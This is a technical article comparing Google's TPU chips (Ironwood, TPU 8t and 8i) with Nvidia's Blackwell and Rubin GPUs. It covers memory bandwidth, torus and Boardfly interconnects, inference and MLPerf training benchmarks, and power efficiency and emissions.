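Mixture-of-experts models make decode even more dependent on memory than the table suggests. If each token goes to one expert in 32, the average expert processes only one token in 32, so the batch would have to contain about 10,000 tokens on Ironwood and 9,000 on the B200 to make the experts compute-bound.

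Bigger batches don't help with the KV cache, because every user has a separate one. Ibarra and colleagues tested Qwen3.5, a Chinese model in which 16 query heads share each set of keys and values. If the cache is in FP8, the chip does 2 × 16 = 32 operations for each byte of cache it reads, about 5% of what Ironwood needs to reach its peak. Padding matters much less here, since the array would be idle most of the time anyway.

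On paper, the B200 should be about 8% faster than Ironwood in memory-bound work. The real difference depends on how much of its advertised bandwidth each chip delivers. *TileBench* (2026) measured 6.54 TB/s on a B200, or 82% of the advertised 8 TB/s. Ironwood would exceed that speed if it delivered more than 89% of its advertised bandwidth. Patel and colleagues report evidence that TPUs use their bandwidth better than GPUs for transfers of 16 to 64 megabytes, about the size of one expert in one layer.

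### Why chips do not sustain their advertised peaks

Nvidia also calculates the arithmetic peak from a clock speed that its chips can't hold for long, so their sustained performance is lower. AMD, its main rival in GPUs, does the same. A higher clock speed takes more power, and a modern chip slows its clock when it gets too hot or reaches its power limit. Heavy matrix multiplication pushes chips to that power limit.

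Patel and colleagues report that, in tests with matrices chosen to maximize speed, Nvidia's Hopper chips reached about 80% of their peak speed, Blackwell between 70% and 80%, and AMD's MI300 series between 50% and 70%. Chips reach a lower share of their peak on real workloads. They also warn that some published tests multiply matrices full of zeros, which takes less power because the transistors don't have to switch, so the clock stays higher than it would with real data.

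Power measurements fit this explanation. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) reports tests of servers with eight B200s or eight B300s at the University of Chicago. When running ViT-Large, an image model that consists of a few large matrix multiplications, the B200 drew 97% of its 1,000-watt limit and the B300 95% of its 1,100-watt limit.

A GPU can also run slowly while well below its power limit. On ConvNeXt, an image model with many small operations, the B300 ran 5.6 times slower than the B200 and drew only 36% of its power limit, evidently because it was idle much of the time. Zand and colleagues suspect either the delay in launching each small operation or immature Nvidia software for the newer chip, but they could not tell which from their data. GPUs handle narrow matrices well, but they can lose most of their speed when a model splits its work into very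 small operations.

Patel and colleagues believe that TPUs get closer to their advertised peaks than GPUs do. If a B200 sustains 75% of its FP8 peak, Ironwood needs to sustain only 73% of its own to match it. However, Ironwood can also fall short of its peak. It too adjusts its voltage and clock speed while running, according to *Ironwood*, a 2025 presentation by Google engineers Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy.

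Results from an older chip give the claim some support. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) reports that a large language model trained at an average of about 60% of the chip's peak speed, twice the 30% rule of thumb for Nvidia GPUs. But this is Google's own figure for one model, which its engineers had tuned for the machine, so it is not a reliable guide to what customers will get from Ironwood.

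### How Google connects its chips

Large models need many chips, which constantly exchange results. TPUs do this over ICI (inter-chip interconnect), a network of direct links that bypasses the host processors. An Ironwood chip has six links, two along each of three axes, and each link carries 200 GB/s, counting traffic both ways. The chip's package contains two separate halves, joined by a connection six times as fast as one of these links.

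Google builds the network from cubes of 64 chips (4 × 4 × 4), each of which fits in one rack. Chips on the outside of a cube have fewer than the six neighbours that inner chips have, so Google connects each chip on a face to the matching chip on the opposite face. These links turn every row of chips into a ring, and a three-dimensional grid connected this way is called a 3D torus. The farthest chip in a ring is half a circuit away, so the longest distance is roughly half that of a plain row.

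Links inside the rack use copper, but links that leave the cube are optical. Jouppi and colleagues say optical links cost more than ten times as much as electrical ones, so the number of optical links affects a system's cost. Each of the cube's six faces has 4 × 4 = 16 chips, and each chip on a face needs one link out of that face, which makes 96 links. Each link needs a transceiver, a device that converts between electrical signals and light, so the cube has 96 transceivers for 64 chips, or 1.5 per chip.

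Counting the chips by position gives the same result. The 8 corner chips need three transceivers each, the 24 other chips along the edges need two, the 24 in the middle of the faces need one, and the 8 inside need none. The total is 24 + 48 + 24 = 96 transceivers.

The optical links lead to optical circuit switches, which use tiny mirrors to send light from any incoming fibre to any outgoing one without converting it to an electrical signal. A full Ironwood system has 144 cubes, with 144 × 64 = 9,216 chips and 144 × 96 = 13,824 optical links. Each switch has 288 ports, so the system needs 48 switches. For TPU v4, Jouppi and colleagues report that the optical network accounts for less than 5% of the system's cost and less than 3% of its power.

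The mirrors let Google build groups of different sizes and shapes, called slices, without anyone moving a cable. To make a slice of 128 chips, the switches connect one face of a cube to the opposite face of another cube, instead of linking each cube back to itself. The two cubes can be anywhere in the data centre. Google can also "twist" the torus by connecting the end of a row to a different row. Jouppi and colleagues report that twisting made exchanges between all chips 1.63 times as fast on a 128-chip slice of TPU v4 and 1.31 times as fast on a 256-chip slice.

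Customers who rent fewer than 64 chips don't get these benefits. Their slices have no optical links and usually no wraparound, and How To Scale Your Model estimates that this typically doubles the time chips spend communicating.

### Routing around failures

Optical switching was originally meant to solve reliability problems. When a job runs on thousands of chips, one failure normally stops the whole job. A TPU v4 system has 4,096 chips and 1,024 host computers. If each host works 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, all the hosts work at once only 36% of the time. If each works 99% of the time, they almost never all work at once.

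With optical switches, Google can use another cube in place of one with a broken host. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that with fixed cables, hosts had to be available 99.9% of the time for the system to do a reasonable amount of useful work. With optical switches, 99% or 99.5% was enough for most slice sizes.

The job still has to restart from its last saved state. On TPU 8t, the system drops the bad chip, brings in a spare, restores the saved state and resumes the job, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

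The switches also help Google start using new hardware sooner. It could use each rack of TPU v4 as soon as that rack was ready, whereas with TPU v3 it had to wait until technicians had installed and tested all 1,024 chips in a system.

### NVLink and the NVL72

Nvidia's scale-up network, NVLink, uses copper connections to link every GPU in an NVL72 rack to a set of switches, which can send data from any GPU to any other. Every GPU is therefore one hop from the other 71, and software doesn't have to consider which chips are neighbours.

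According to How To Scale Your Model, a switched network delivers data anywhere in a single fast hop, while a torus is much cheaper and simpler to wire. A torus can also grow much larger because each chip needs only six links, regardless of the total number of chips. Adding chips to a switched network requires more switch ports and eventually more layers of switches.

Google linked chips in large groups long before Nvidia did. Until the NVL72, most Nvidia customers had eight GPUs per NVLink group. SemiAnalysis's *AI inference glossary* explains that a model too big for eight GPUs had to be split by layers across servers, because the network between servers was slow. TPU customers already had links about as fast as NVLink across a whole system.

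### The cost of extra hops

The disadvantage of a torus is that data may need many hops to get from one chip to another. Gupta and Mugazambi give the example of 1,024 chips arranged 8 × 8 × 16. Data travels at most halfway around each ring, so the worst case is 8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 hops, and the average is about half that. A message that makes eight hops uses capacity on eight links, which slows other messages down.

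TPU 8i has shorter paths because Google replaced the torus with a network called Boardfly. Four chips form a board, eight boards form a group, and up to 36 groups form the whole system. Every board in a group has a direct link to every other board, and every group has an optical link to every other group. The longest route is then seven hops:

- three hops to get to the chip with the right optical link: one within the first board, one to another board in the group, and one within that board
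- one optical hop to the destination group
- three more hops to the destination chip, again within a board, between boards and within a board

This count is based on direct links between all four chips on a board, as in Google's diagram. Gupta and Mugazambi say the shorter routes reduce delays by up to 50% in workloads where the chips communicate a lot.

A rough calculation shows why the number of hops matters for fast responses. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 mixture-of-experts layers. Each one sends tokens out to their experts and then collects the results, which makes 116 exchanges for every new token. How To Scale Your Model uses a delay of about one microsecond per hop in an example for an older TPU. At that rate, the worst case of 16 hops per exchange on the torus would add 1.9 milliseconds per token, and the worst case of seven on Boardfly would add 0.8. For a user who receives 100 tokens per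 second, or one every 10 milliseconds, those delays would take up 19% and 8% of the available time.

The gap with Nvidia is narrower for small groups of chips. In a single cube of 64 chips, about the size of an NVL72, the longest route is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 hops. Ibarra and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that test results they had not yet published would show the torus to be faster than Nvidia's switches in many cases when chips send small messages to experts.

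### Which workloads benefit from which network

A torus works well for dense training. After each step, the chips have to add up their proposed changes to the weights, which they can do by passing partial sums around the rings. Each transfer goes to a direct neighbour and all links are busy at once, so the long distance across the torus hardly matters. Google therefore kept the torus for TPU 8t. On Nvidia hardware, a training job with thousands of chips has to send data between 72-GPU racks over a slower network.

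Large groups also help when a job needs an enormous amount of fast memory. The 9,216 chips of a full Ironwood system together have 1.77 petabytes of HBM. The lookup tables in recommendation systems can take up several terabytes. Most language models need far less for inference. In the common 4-bit format, even Kimi K3 would fit on eight Ironwood chips, or nine B200s, with little room for caches. An operator might still spread a model over hundreds of chips so that each reads fewer weights per token, but the chips then spend more time communicating.

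Single-hop switching is most useful for mixture-of-experts models, where Google's engineers ran into the limits of the torus. In *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)*, Jajoo, Mehta and colleagues describe training a mixture-of-experts model with 110 billion weights on 64 Ironwood chips. They first placed different experts on different chips, but exchanging tokens between chips became a bottleneck they could not remove. They got better results by storing part of every layer on each chip and collecting the rest when needed.

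The links can also be too slow for splitting individual layers in dense models. Ironwood can do about 11,500 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to send one byte along one axis of the torus. According to Jajoo and colleagues, splitting a layer across four chips is only worthwhile if the layer's widest part has more than 4 × 11,500 = 46,000 numbers. In Llama 3 70B, the widest part has 28,672, so the chips would spend much of their time waiting for data from each other.

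Ironwood can avoid some of that waiting because its SparseCores, which Google originally designed for recommendation systems, can handle communication while the main arrays continue to multiply. Jajoo and colleagues found that this shortened training steps by 22% for a dense model with short texts and by 15% for the mixture-of-experts model, but by only 5% with very long texts.

### Why the largest slices are rare

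Few jobs use anything close to 9,216 chips at once. One reason is that failures become more likely as a slice grows. A full Ironwood system has 2,304 hosts, and if each works 99.9% of the time, all of them work at once only 10% of the time. A job that uses every chip also leaves no spare cubes to replace a broken one. A slice of 8,192 chips is much easier to keep running because it leaves 16 cubes in reserve. Patel and colleagues say the benefit of larger slices already shrinks as they approach about 8,000 chips, because larger slices are available less often.

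Large slices also leave other chips unused. Two slices of 2,048 chips would fill a TPU v4 system, leaving no spares. Jouppi and colleagues explain that in practice Google could run only one such slice and would have to use the remaining chips for smaller jobs.

They also sampled the slices in use at Google on one day in November 2022. Slices of fewer than 64 chips made up 29% of the sample, and those of 64 to 384 chips another 44%. Only 12% had 1,024 chips or more, and the largest common size was 3,072, three quarters of the system. Training runs have become much larger since then, and Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that slices of thousands of TPUs were common.

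The largest training runs need more chips than a single torus contains, so they also depend on Google's slower data-centre network. That network can connect up to 147,456 Ironwood chips, or 16 full systems.

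## Measured speed in training and inference

In the first independent inference test of Ironwood, published in September 2026, Google's chip produced slightly more tokens than Nvidia's B200 and B300 when each user received them slowly, but fewer at most higher speeds. For training, Google entered Ironwood in the November 2026 round of MLPerf, the industry's standard benchmark. Google's best-documented result used a different number of chips from Nvidia's, so it is hard to tell which chip is faster.

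### Ironwood against Blackwell in inference

SemiAnalysis ran the inference test as part of InferenceX, a benchmark it repeats on many chips as their software improves. The chips served Qwen3.5 397B, a mixture-of-experts model, in FP8. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000, roughly the lengths of a long magazine article and a page-and-a-half summary.

Ibarra and colleagues varied the number of simultaneous requests to measure how each chip's total throughput changed with the speed each user received. At 20 tokens per second per user, they measured 9,364 tokens per second for each Ironwood chip, 8,903 for the B200 and 8,925 for the B300, so Ironwood led by about 5%. These totals include prompt tokens, which the chips read but did not generate. About a ninth of the total, or 1,040 tokens per second on Ironwood, was new text.

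Ironwood trailed on most of the rest of the curve. For two other points, Ibarra and colleagues give only the cost per million tokens, but that figure and the hourly cost for each chip implied by their cost model give approximate speeds. The table shows total tokens per second per chip.

| Condition | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second per user (measured) | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
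| Median response time of 20 seconds (calculated) | about 3,430 | about 4,530 | about 4,760 |
| 100 tokens per second per user (calculated) | about 1,860 | about 2,170 | about 2,270 |

The calculated rows assume that SemiAnalysis used the same hourly costs for outside customers at every point. On that assumption, Ironwood was about 14% slower than the B200 and 18% slower than the B300 at 100 tokens per second per user. Its lower memory bandwidth alone would explain a gap of about 8%.

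The gap was wider at equal response times (24% and 28% at 20 seconds). At around 30 seconds, the B200 even had a lower cost per token than Ironwood, so Ironwood produced at most 70% as many tokens per chip.

Response time includes the wait for the first token, which was longer on Ironwood. With 256 requests in progress, the load at which Ironwood had its 5% lead, the mean wait was 5.41 seconds, compared with 3.75 on the B200 and 2.40 on the B300. To finish an answer in the same total time as the GPUs, Ironwood has to generate the remaining tokens faster, which means serving fewer users at once.

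Computation accounts for very little of this 5.41-second wait. According to Google, Qwen3.5 uses 17 billion of its 397 billion weights for each token, so reading the 8,000-token prompt takes about 2 × 17 billion × 8,000 = 272 trillion operations. One Ironwood chip running at peak speed would need 59 milliseconds. Nearly all of the wait must therefore come from queueing and from software that uses only part of the chip. One of Google's fixes supports this explanation. Removing the padding from the KV cache also cut the median wait by 95%, because requests no longer had to wait for free memory.

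By the same arithmetic, Ironwood and the B200 each used only about 7% of its peak speed. At 9,364 tokens per second, Ironwood did about 318 trillion useful operations per second with the weights. Both percentages leave out attention, which would raise them somewhat.

The part of the curve that matters depends on what the customer sells. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that a typical company offering DeepSeek R1 through the marketplace OpenRouter delivered about 35 tokens per second to each user, fairly close to the point where Ironwood did best. The "fast modes" that AI companies sell at a premium run at roughly 100 tokens per second, where Nvidia's chips were ahead.

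With FP4, Nvidia's chips remain ahead of Ironwood, according to Ibarra and colleagues, although the model then loses some quality.

### Disaggregated serving

In this test, the same chips did both prefill and decode, which is called aggregated serving, so new prompts interrupted answers in progress. At Ironwood's best point, about one new prompt arrived per second per chip. Even at peak speed, processing that prompt would take 59 milliseconds, longer than the 50 milliseconds between tokens for a user who gets 20 per second. Serving software can spread out the delay by processing a prompt in pieces, but the work still takes time away from decode.

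Disaggregated serving runs the two stages of inference on separate groups of chips. One group processes the prompt and builds the KV cache, then sends the cache over the network to the other group, which generates the answer. The operator can tune each group for its stage and size it to fit the workload.

On Nvidia's hardware, Patel and colleagues found that disaggregated serving of DeepSeek R1 beat aggregated serving at almost all speeds per user. Disaggregated serving works especially well in an NVL72 rack, where an operator can spread a model's experts over many GPUs. Qwen3.5, for example, has 512 experts, so eight devices would hold 64 each, while 72 would hold about seven each. With fewer experts to hold, each GPU has more memory left for caches. Each expert also receives tokens from many more users, so the chip does more work with every weight it fetches.

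The GB200 NVL72's advantage over an eight-GPU B200 server depends heavily on the speed each user gets. At 60 tokens per second per user, the NVL72 produced almost three times as many tokens per GPU. At 130, the advantage had nearly disappeared, because fast responses require small batches, which fit on eight GPUs.

SemiAnalysis also compared Ironwood, still using aggregated serving, with a GB300 NVL72 using disaggregated serving. The two delivered similar numbers of tokens per dollar at very short and very long response times, but in between the GB300 delivered about 30% more. In the firm's model, an hour on a GB300 costs at least about twice as much as an hour on Ironwood, so the GB300 must have delivered around 2.5 to 3 times as many tokens per chip in that middle range.

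This result reflects Google's public software more than the chip. Google has long used disaggregated serving for Gemini, but Ibarra and colleagues write that it had started adapting the method for outside customers only a couple of months before the test. They expected Ironwood to catch up within a few months, partly because a TPU network can spread experts over more than a thousand chips instead of 72. A customer who needed to serve a large model in September would still have had to use the slower method or write the missing software.

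### Speculative decoding

The comparison with the B200 and B300 also left out speculative decoding on both sides. This technique uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle during decode while the chip fetches weights.

A small model first predicts the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the predictions in one pass, as it would process a short prompt. It keeps the predictions up to the first one that differs from what it would have generated, and replaces that one with its own token. The quality of the answer stays the same because every token is one the large model has either checked or generated.

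Finn's hardware, for example, takes 12.75 milliseconds per decode step, which normally gives each user one token. If the small model guesses three tokens and the first two are right, the user gets three tokens from the same step, the two correct guesses and the large model's correction of the third. That works out to 4.25 milliseconds per token, plus the time for guessing.

The gain shrinks on a busy system. With three guessed tokens, each user takes up four places in each pass, so Finn's hardware would reach its arithmetic limit at about 74 users instead of 295. Mixture-of-experts models may also gain less, because each guessed token can need different experts and the chip must fetch their weights too.

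Ibarra and colleagues say Google's team first needs to optimise speculative decoding in its public software. They believe Ironwood will keep its advantage in tokens per dollar once both it and Nvidia's GPUs use speculative decoding and disaggregated serving, but they had not yet measured this.

### Who tuned the software, and for which model

Google's own engineers tuned the TPU software for the test with Inferact, a company that works on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. They used TorchTPU, Google's software for running PyTorch programs on TPUs, which was still in private testing. Ibarra and colleagues report that the work on this first model took hundreds of engineering hours.

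Some of the individual fixes changed the result by more than Ironwood's 5% lead:

- Moving an exchange between chips to the SparseCores, and overlapping its steps, raised throughput by 4% to 14%, depending on the load.
- Rewriting the code that sorts tokens by expert raised it by 12%.
- Fetching stored data while the chip was still calculating raised it by 11% with 512 simultaneous requests.

Another fix combined two exchanges of data between the chips. The software had been collecting two small lists from all the chips separately, one of the experts each token needed and one of the weights to give them. When Google measured the change on DeepSeek-V3, it saved about 80 microseconds per layer, or about 4.6 milliseconds per pass through the model's 58 layers that use experts. That is almost half of the 10 milliseconds available for each token when a user receives 100 tokens per second.

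Google also tuned for the benchmark. It added special settings for four simultaneous requests, one of the loads that InferenceX tests, and gained 13% at that load. Another round of tuning made the system 9% faster with four requests but 5% slower with eight. A customer whose load falls between the tested points might not see the full benefit.

Nvidia's engineers also helped to validate and optimise the settings for its GPUs in InferenceX, according to Patel and colleagues, and the company supplied much of the hardware. The test therefore compares two systems that their makers had prepared carefully. The systems still differ for customers, because developers of open models and serving software usually support Nvidia's chips from the day a model comes out, whereas Google had optimised its new software for only one large model.

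Google also chose which model to start with. Ibarra and colleagues argue that it makes sense to begin with models whose dimensions suit the TPU's large arrays, since others need new low-level code just to reach parity. The Qwen3.5 results show that Ironwood can compete with Blackwell on a large modern model after enough work, but not how it would perform on gpt-oss, where padding limits utilization of the arrays to 25% in attention.

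The prompts were also random, so no two requests shared any text. Real coding agents repeatedly send the same instructions and conversation history, and a system that keeps the cache for that text can avoid most of the prefill. Speed then depends more on how much cache the system can store and how quickly it can fetch it. In November, Shan, Ibarra and Quilici examined such agent sessions in *The Iron(wood) Throne* (2026).

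### Training in MLPerf

MLPerf is a set of tests from MLCommons, an industry group whose members include the chip makers. Companies run the tests on their own systems and submit the results. The training tests measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. Training times vary by chance, so companies run each test several times, drop the best and worst results, and average the rest. Even then, MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* puts the uncertainty at very roughly 5% for most tests.

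Google has submitted TPUs to MLPerf only occasionally. In November 2024, it entered both v5p and Trillium, and xpu.pub (2024) called Google the only real alternative to Nvidia in that round. A year later, insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) listed 20 participants, and Google was not among them.

Google returned to MLPerf Training in June 2026 with a result for training DeepSeek-V3 on Nvidia's chips. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), Google praises the system's efficiency across several "NVLink domains". NVLink is Nvidia's network, so the chips must have been Nvidia GPUs. The results table in Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell Tops Every MLPerf 6.0 Training Benchmark* also shows no DeepSeek-V3 entry from any other chip maker.

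The inference tests have a similar gap. Kim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that Google did not enter Ironwood in version 6.0, although it had entered Trillium in an earlier round. A missing entry is only weak evidence that a chip is slow. Preparing one takes engineers away from other work, which is how xpu.pub explained Intel's absence in 2024. Google also had few outside customers to impress before it began selling TPUs.

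Google finally entered Ironwood in the training round of 16 November 2026. Google (2026) announced ten results, some on Ironwood and some on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems. This description is more likely to be right than a Chinese news item, 东方财富网's *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (2026), which credits all ten results to Ironwood.

The news item reports that 640 Ironwood chips reached the target accuracy in 18.02 minutes on a new test of reinforcement learning. In this test, a model writes code, the system checks whether the code works, and training makes successful answers more likely. The system wrote code and updated the model at the same time, so the chips doing the training spent less than 3% of their time waiting.

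Nvidia's best result in the new reinforcement-learning test was 10.44 minutes on 1,024 Rubin GPUs, according to NVIDIA (2026). That is 10,691 chip-minutes, compared with 11,533 for Ironwood, which took 18.02 minutes on 640 chips. If both companies ran the same test under the same rules, Ironwood needed only 8% more chip time than Rubin, even though Rubin's peak FP8 speed is 3.8 times Ironwood's.

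That is a good result for Google, but it probably makes Ironwood look better than it is. Some steps in reinforcement learning, such as waiting for the longest answer or running the code, hardly get faster with more chips. A larger cluster therefore uses its chips less efficiently, and Nvidia's was 60% larger. A fair comparison would need results for the same number of chips, or at least for several sizes of each system.

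In the June round, the cloud company CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GB300 GPUs and in 2.02 minutes on 8,192. CoreWeave calls this near-linear scaling, but four times as many chips made training only 2.7 times as fast. Measured in chip-minutes, the same GPU therefore looks almost a third less productive in the larger cluster.

Training settings can matter more than hardware. In an MLPerf division with looser rules, the server maker HPE cut the time to train Llama 3.1 405B on one GB300 rack from 475 minutes to 50, mainly by using smaller batches and a shorter warm-up phase.

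### Frontier models trained on TPUs

Gemini 3 is strong evidence that TPUs work at the largest scale. According to Ibarra and colleagues, Anthropic also uses them mainly for training, so TPUs work for at least one demanding customer outside Google.

It is impossible to tell from a finished model how fast the chips were. Peake's estimate of 10²⁵ multiply-and-add steps equals about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A full Ironwood system of 9,216 chips, with a 16-bit peak of about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, would finish them in 18 days at 60% utilisation and in 36 days at 30%. The model would be the same either way, and a rich company can make up for slow chips by using more of them.

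The model's quality is even weaker evidence of chip speed, since it depends on the data, the network's design and the researchers' skill. A direct comparison would require training the same model to the same quality on both kinds of chip and publishing the times. AI companies have little reason to do that with a leading model, because each run is expensive.

Published utilisation figures are a poor substitute for direct speed measurements. Utilisation tends to fall as peak speeds rise, because memory and networks don't improve as quickly. The 60% that Google's engineers reported for TPU v4 is therefore a weak guide to utilisation on Ironwood, whose 16-bit peak speed is more than eight times as high.

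### First results for Rubin and the eighth generation

Most of what is known about Rubin's speed comes from Nvidia and its partners. In the November round of MLPerf, 1,024 Rubin GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 4.14 minutes, compared with 8.03 minutes for the same number of GB300s. NVIDIA reports smaller gains per GPU in the other six tests:

- 1.6 times for gpt-oss 20B and Llama 3.1 8B
- 1.5 times for fine-tuning Llama 2 70B and for FLUX.1, an image generator
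- 1.4 times for reinforcement learning and for a recommendation system

All of these fall short of the 2.3-fold increase in peak dense FP4 throughput. Rubin's software is still new, and Nvidia has already published faster reruns of three tests, though MLCommons has not verified them. The fastest DeepSeek-V3 result of the round came from 10,240 of the older GB300s, so a larger cluster of slower chips can still finish sooner.

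In the September round of MLPerf Inference, a system of 72 Rubin GPUs was 95% faster than the GB300, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). The article mentions entries from AMD, Nvidia and Intel but none from Google.

CoreWeave had published much larger gains for Rubin in July, including ten times the output per megawatt of a GB200 NVL72 at about 150 tokens per second per user. Ibarra and colleagues point out that the GB200 figures dated from 2025, when its software was much slower. Compared with the GB200's results from July 2026, Rubin's tokens were about a third cheaper at up to 100 tokens per second per user and two thirds cheaper at 200. Because Rubin costs more per hour, those savings imply almost three times as many tokens per GPU at the lower speeds and nearly six times as many at 200. CoreWeave ran the test on a single pre-production rack with DeepSeek R1,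 an old model by then, and SemiAnalysis had not verified the results.

Nvidia also entered Rubin in MLPerf Endpoints, a new test for AI agents. In *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, Koparkar (2026), who works for Nvidia, claims more than ten times the throughput per watt of the previous generation. This figure measures output for a given amount of power, so it doesn't show how much faster each GPU is.

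TPU 8t and 8i have no comparable results yet. The speeds Google has announced for them are peaks and design goals, and SemiAnalysis had not tested the 8i when it published its Ironwood results. Ibarra and colleagues nevertheless expect the 8i to compete with Rubin NVL72, because it adds FP4 and a network with shorter routes. A single Rubin chip is much faster according to its specifications, so the 8i would have to compete mainly on price or by using many more chips. SemiAnalysis plans to test both companies' chips in FP4, which would remove the main restriction on Nvidia's chips in the September comparison.

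## Power efficiency

Google's TPUs have long done more work per watt than Nvidia's GPUs. The first TPU did more than ten times as much as the GPU of its day, and TPU v4 did about twice as much as the A100. The comparison between Ironwood and Blackwell is much less clear. Ironwood may have produced anywhere from 3% fewer to 45% more tokens per joule than the B200 at Ironwood's best point in the September inference test. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about what Google's public power figure for Ironwood includes.

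### Why power matters beyond the electricity bill

If a site's electricity supply is fixed, efficiency limits how much computing its owner can sell. Patel and colleagues judged in November 2025 that power was the main bottleneck in Google's deployment of TPUs.

A site with 100 megawatts of power can hold about 66,700 chips if each needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. If an equally fast chip needs only 1.2 kilowatts, the site can hold about 83,300. The electricity bill stays the same, because the site still draws 100 megawatts, but the owner has 25% more tokens to sell. The owner also has to buy 25% more chips, so efficiency is worth most to companies that have money and customers but no spare power.

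### Four ways to measure efficiency

- **Peak arithmetic per watt** is a chip's advertised peak speed divided by its rated power. It is easy to calculate, but it ignores utilisation.
- **Tokens per joule** is the number of tokens per second divided by the power in watts, since a watt is one joule per second. It depends on the model, the number format and the speed each user receives.
- **Tokens per second per megawatt** usually counts all the power the site takes from the grid, including power for host processors, networks and cooling. SemiAnalysis reports it in its inference benchmark next to speed and cost.
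- **Emissions per unit of computation** is the amount of greenhouse gas released for a given number of operations. It can include the emissions from making the chip.

One of these measures can improve while another stays the same. Adding FP4 circuits can double a chip's peak arithmetic per watt, but a customer who stays with FP8 gains nothing. Cleaner electricity lowers emissions without raising tokens per joule. A new model that needs fewer operations for the same answer raises tokens per joule but leaves emissions per operation about the same.

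The result also depends on whether the calculation uses peak or average power. An operator has to build enough power capacity for the most the chips can draw, but its electricity bill depends on their average draw.

### The first TPU against the K80

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compared the first TPU with an Intel Haswell CPU and Nvidia's K80 GPU, both of which Google was using at the time. The tests used six neural networks that represented 95% of Google's inference work. All six were tiny by today's standards, with at most 100 million weights each.

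The TPU was on average 15.3 times as fast as one K80 processor and 29.2 times as fast as one Haswell, with each network weighted by how much Google used it. On individual networks, the TPU ranged from no faster than the K80 to 60 times as fast.

Response-time limits explain much of the difference. One application had to answer 99% of its requests within about 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit, the K80 had to use small batches, which cut its throughput to 37% of its maximum, while the TPU could still reach 80% of its own.

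The TPU drew 40 watts when busy, compared with 98 for a K80 processor. Its lead in efficiency depends heavily on the measure:

- By peak operations per rated watt, the TPU was about 66 times as efficient as the K80. This compares the TPU's 8-bit operations with the K80's floating-point operations.
- By work done per watt, leaving out the host server, it was 25 to 29 times as efficient.
- With the host server's power included, it was 14 to 16 times as efficient.

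At 10% load, the TPU still drew 88% of its full-load power, compared with 66% for the K80 and 56% for the Haswell. Google had designed the chip in a hurry and left out many energy-saving features.

The comparison with the Haswell CPU was also somewhat unfair, because most of the CPU's results used floating-point arithmetic. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that 8-bit software on the CPU could cut the TPU's lead in performance per watt, excluding the host's power, from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

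Another objection was that Nvidia had newer chips by the time the paper came out. The P40 could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 250 watts. The TPU could do 92 trillion at 75 watts, which gave it 6.5 times the P40's peak performance per rated watt, although Google had made it with an older manufacturing process. Google's engineers replied that the P40 was not available in early 2015, and that using the K80's type of memory would have tripled the TPU's speed while adding only 10 watts.

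### TPU v4 against the A100

In 2023, Jouppi and colleagues compared TPU v4 with Nvidia's A100 using MLPerf benchmark results. Both chips went into service in 2020 and used the same generation of manufacturing technology. With about the same number of chips, TPU v4 was 1.15 times as fast at training BERT, a language model, and 1.67 times as fast at training ResNet, an image model, although the A100's advertised peak speed was 13% higher.

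Google also measured the power each chip drew in 64-chip systems. On BERT, an A100 drew 380 watts and a TPU v4 drew 197. On ResNet, they drew 273 and 206. Multiplying TPU v4's advantages in speed and power gives it about 2.2 times the A100's performance per watt on both models. This is approximate because the speeds come from systems of about 4,000 chips, while the power figures come from the 64-chip systems.

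The engineers could not fully explain the difference in power but suggested several causes. TPU v4 has four times as much on-chip memory as the A100, so it can fetch data in larger blocks. Its 128-wide arrays use each input 128 times before reading it again, whereas the A100's small matrix units use it four times. The A100 also needs a register file about 100 times as large to keep track of its many threads, and reading from a larger memory takes more energy.

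The paper left out the H100, which Nvidia had announced in 2022. Jouppi and colleagues explained that none of the big clouds offered it when they did the research, and that its proper rival would be a later TPU made with similar technology. Those are good reasons in a comparison of who designs more efficient chips, but the omission makes the paper less helpful to a customer who was choosing a chip in 2023. The H100 has about three times the A100's 16-bit peak and 1.75 times its rated power, or about 1.7 times as much peak arithmetic per watt. If it reached the same fraction of its peak and drew the same fraction of its rated power as the A100 did, TPU v4's efficiency lead would shrink from 2.2 times to about 1.3.

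The paper's most striking claim was that training on TPU v4 in Google's cloud caused about 20 times less carbon dioxide than training on a comparable chip in a typical company's own data centre. Only a small part of that comes from the chip:

1. Google assumed that TPU v4 did twice as much work per watt.
2. An average data centre used 1.57 units of electricity for every unit that reached its computers, and Google's used 1.10. This raises the factor to 2 × 1.57 / 1.10 = 2.85.
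3. The average grid released 475 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, compared with 74 for Google's electricity in Oklahoma. This raises the factor to about 18.

A customer who rented GPUs in the same Oklahoma data centre would get the last two benefits as well.

### Google's studies of emissions

Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured five TPUs, from the v4i inference chip to Trillium, in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*. They all work at Google and compared TPUs only with other TPUs, so their results don't show whether a TPU is cleaner than a GPU.

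They introduced a measure called compute carbon intensity (CCI), the emissions for every 10¹⁸ operations that chips actually perform. For Trillium, it works out as follows:

1. Google's machines used 0.86 kilowatt-hours for 10¹⁸ operations.
2. Google's electricity caused an average of 135 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour in 2023, after credit for its purchases of clean energy. That makes about 118 grams for the electricity.
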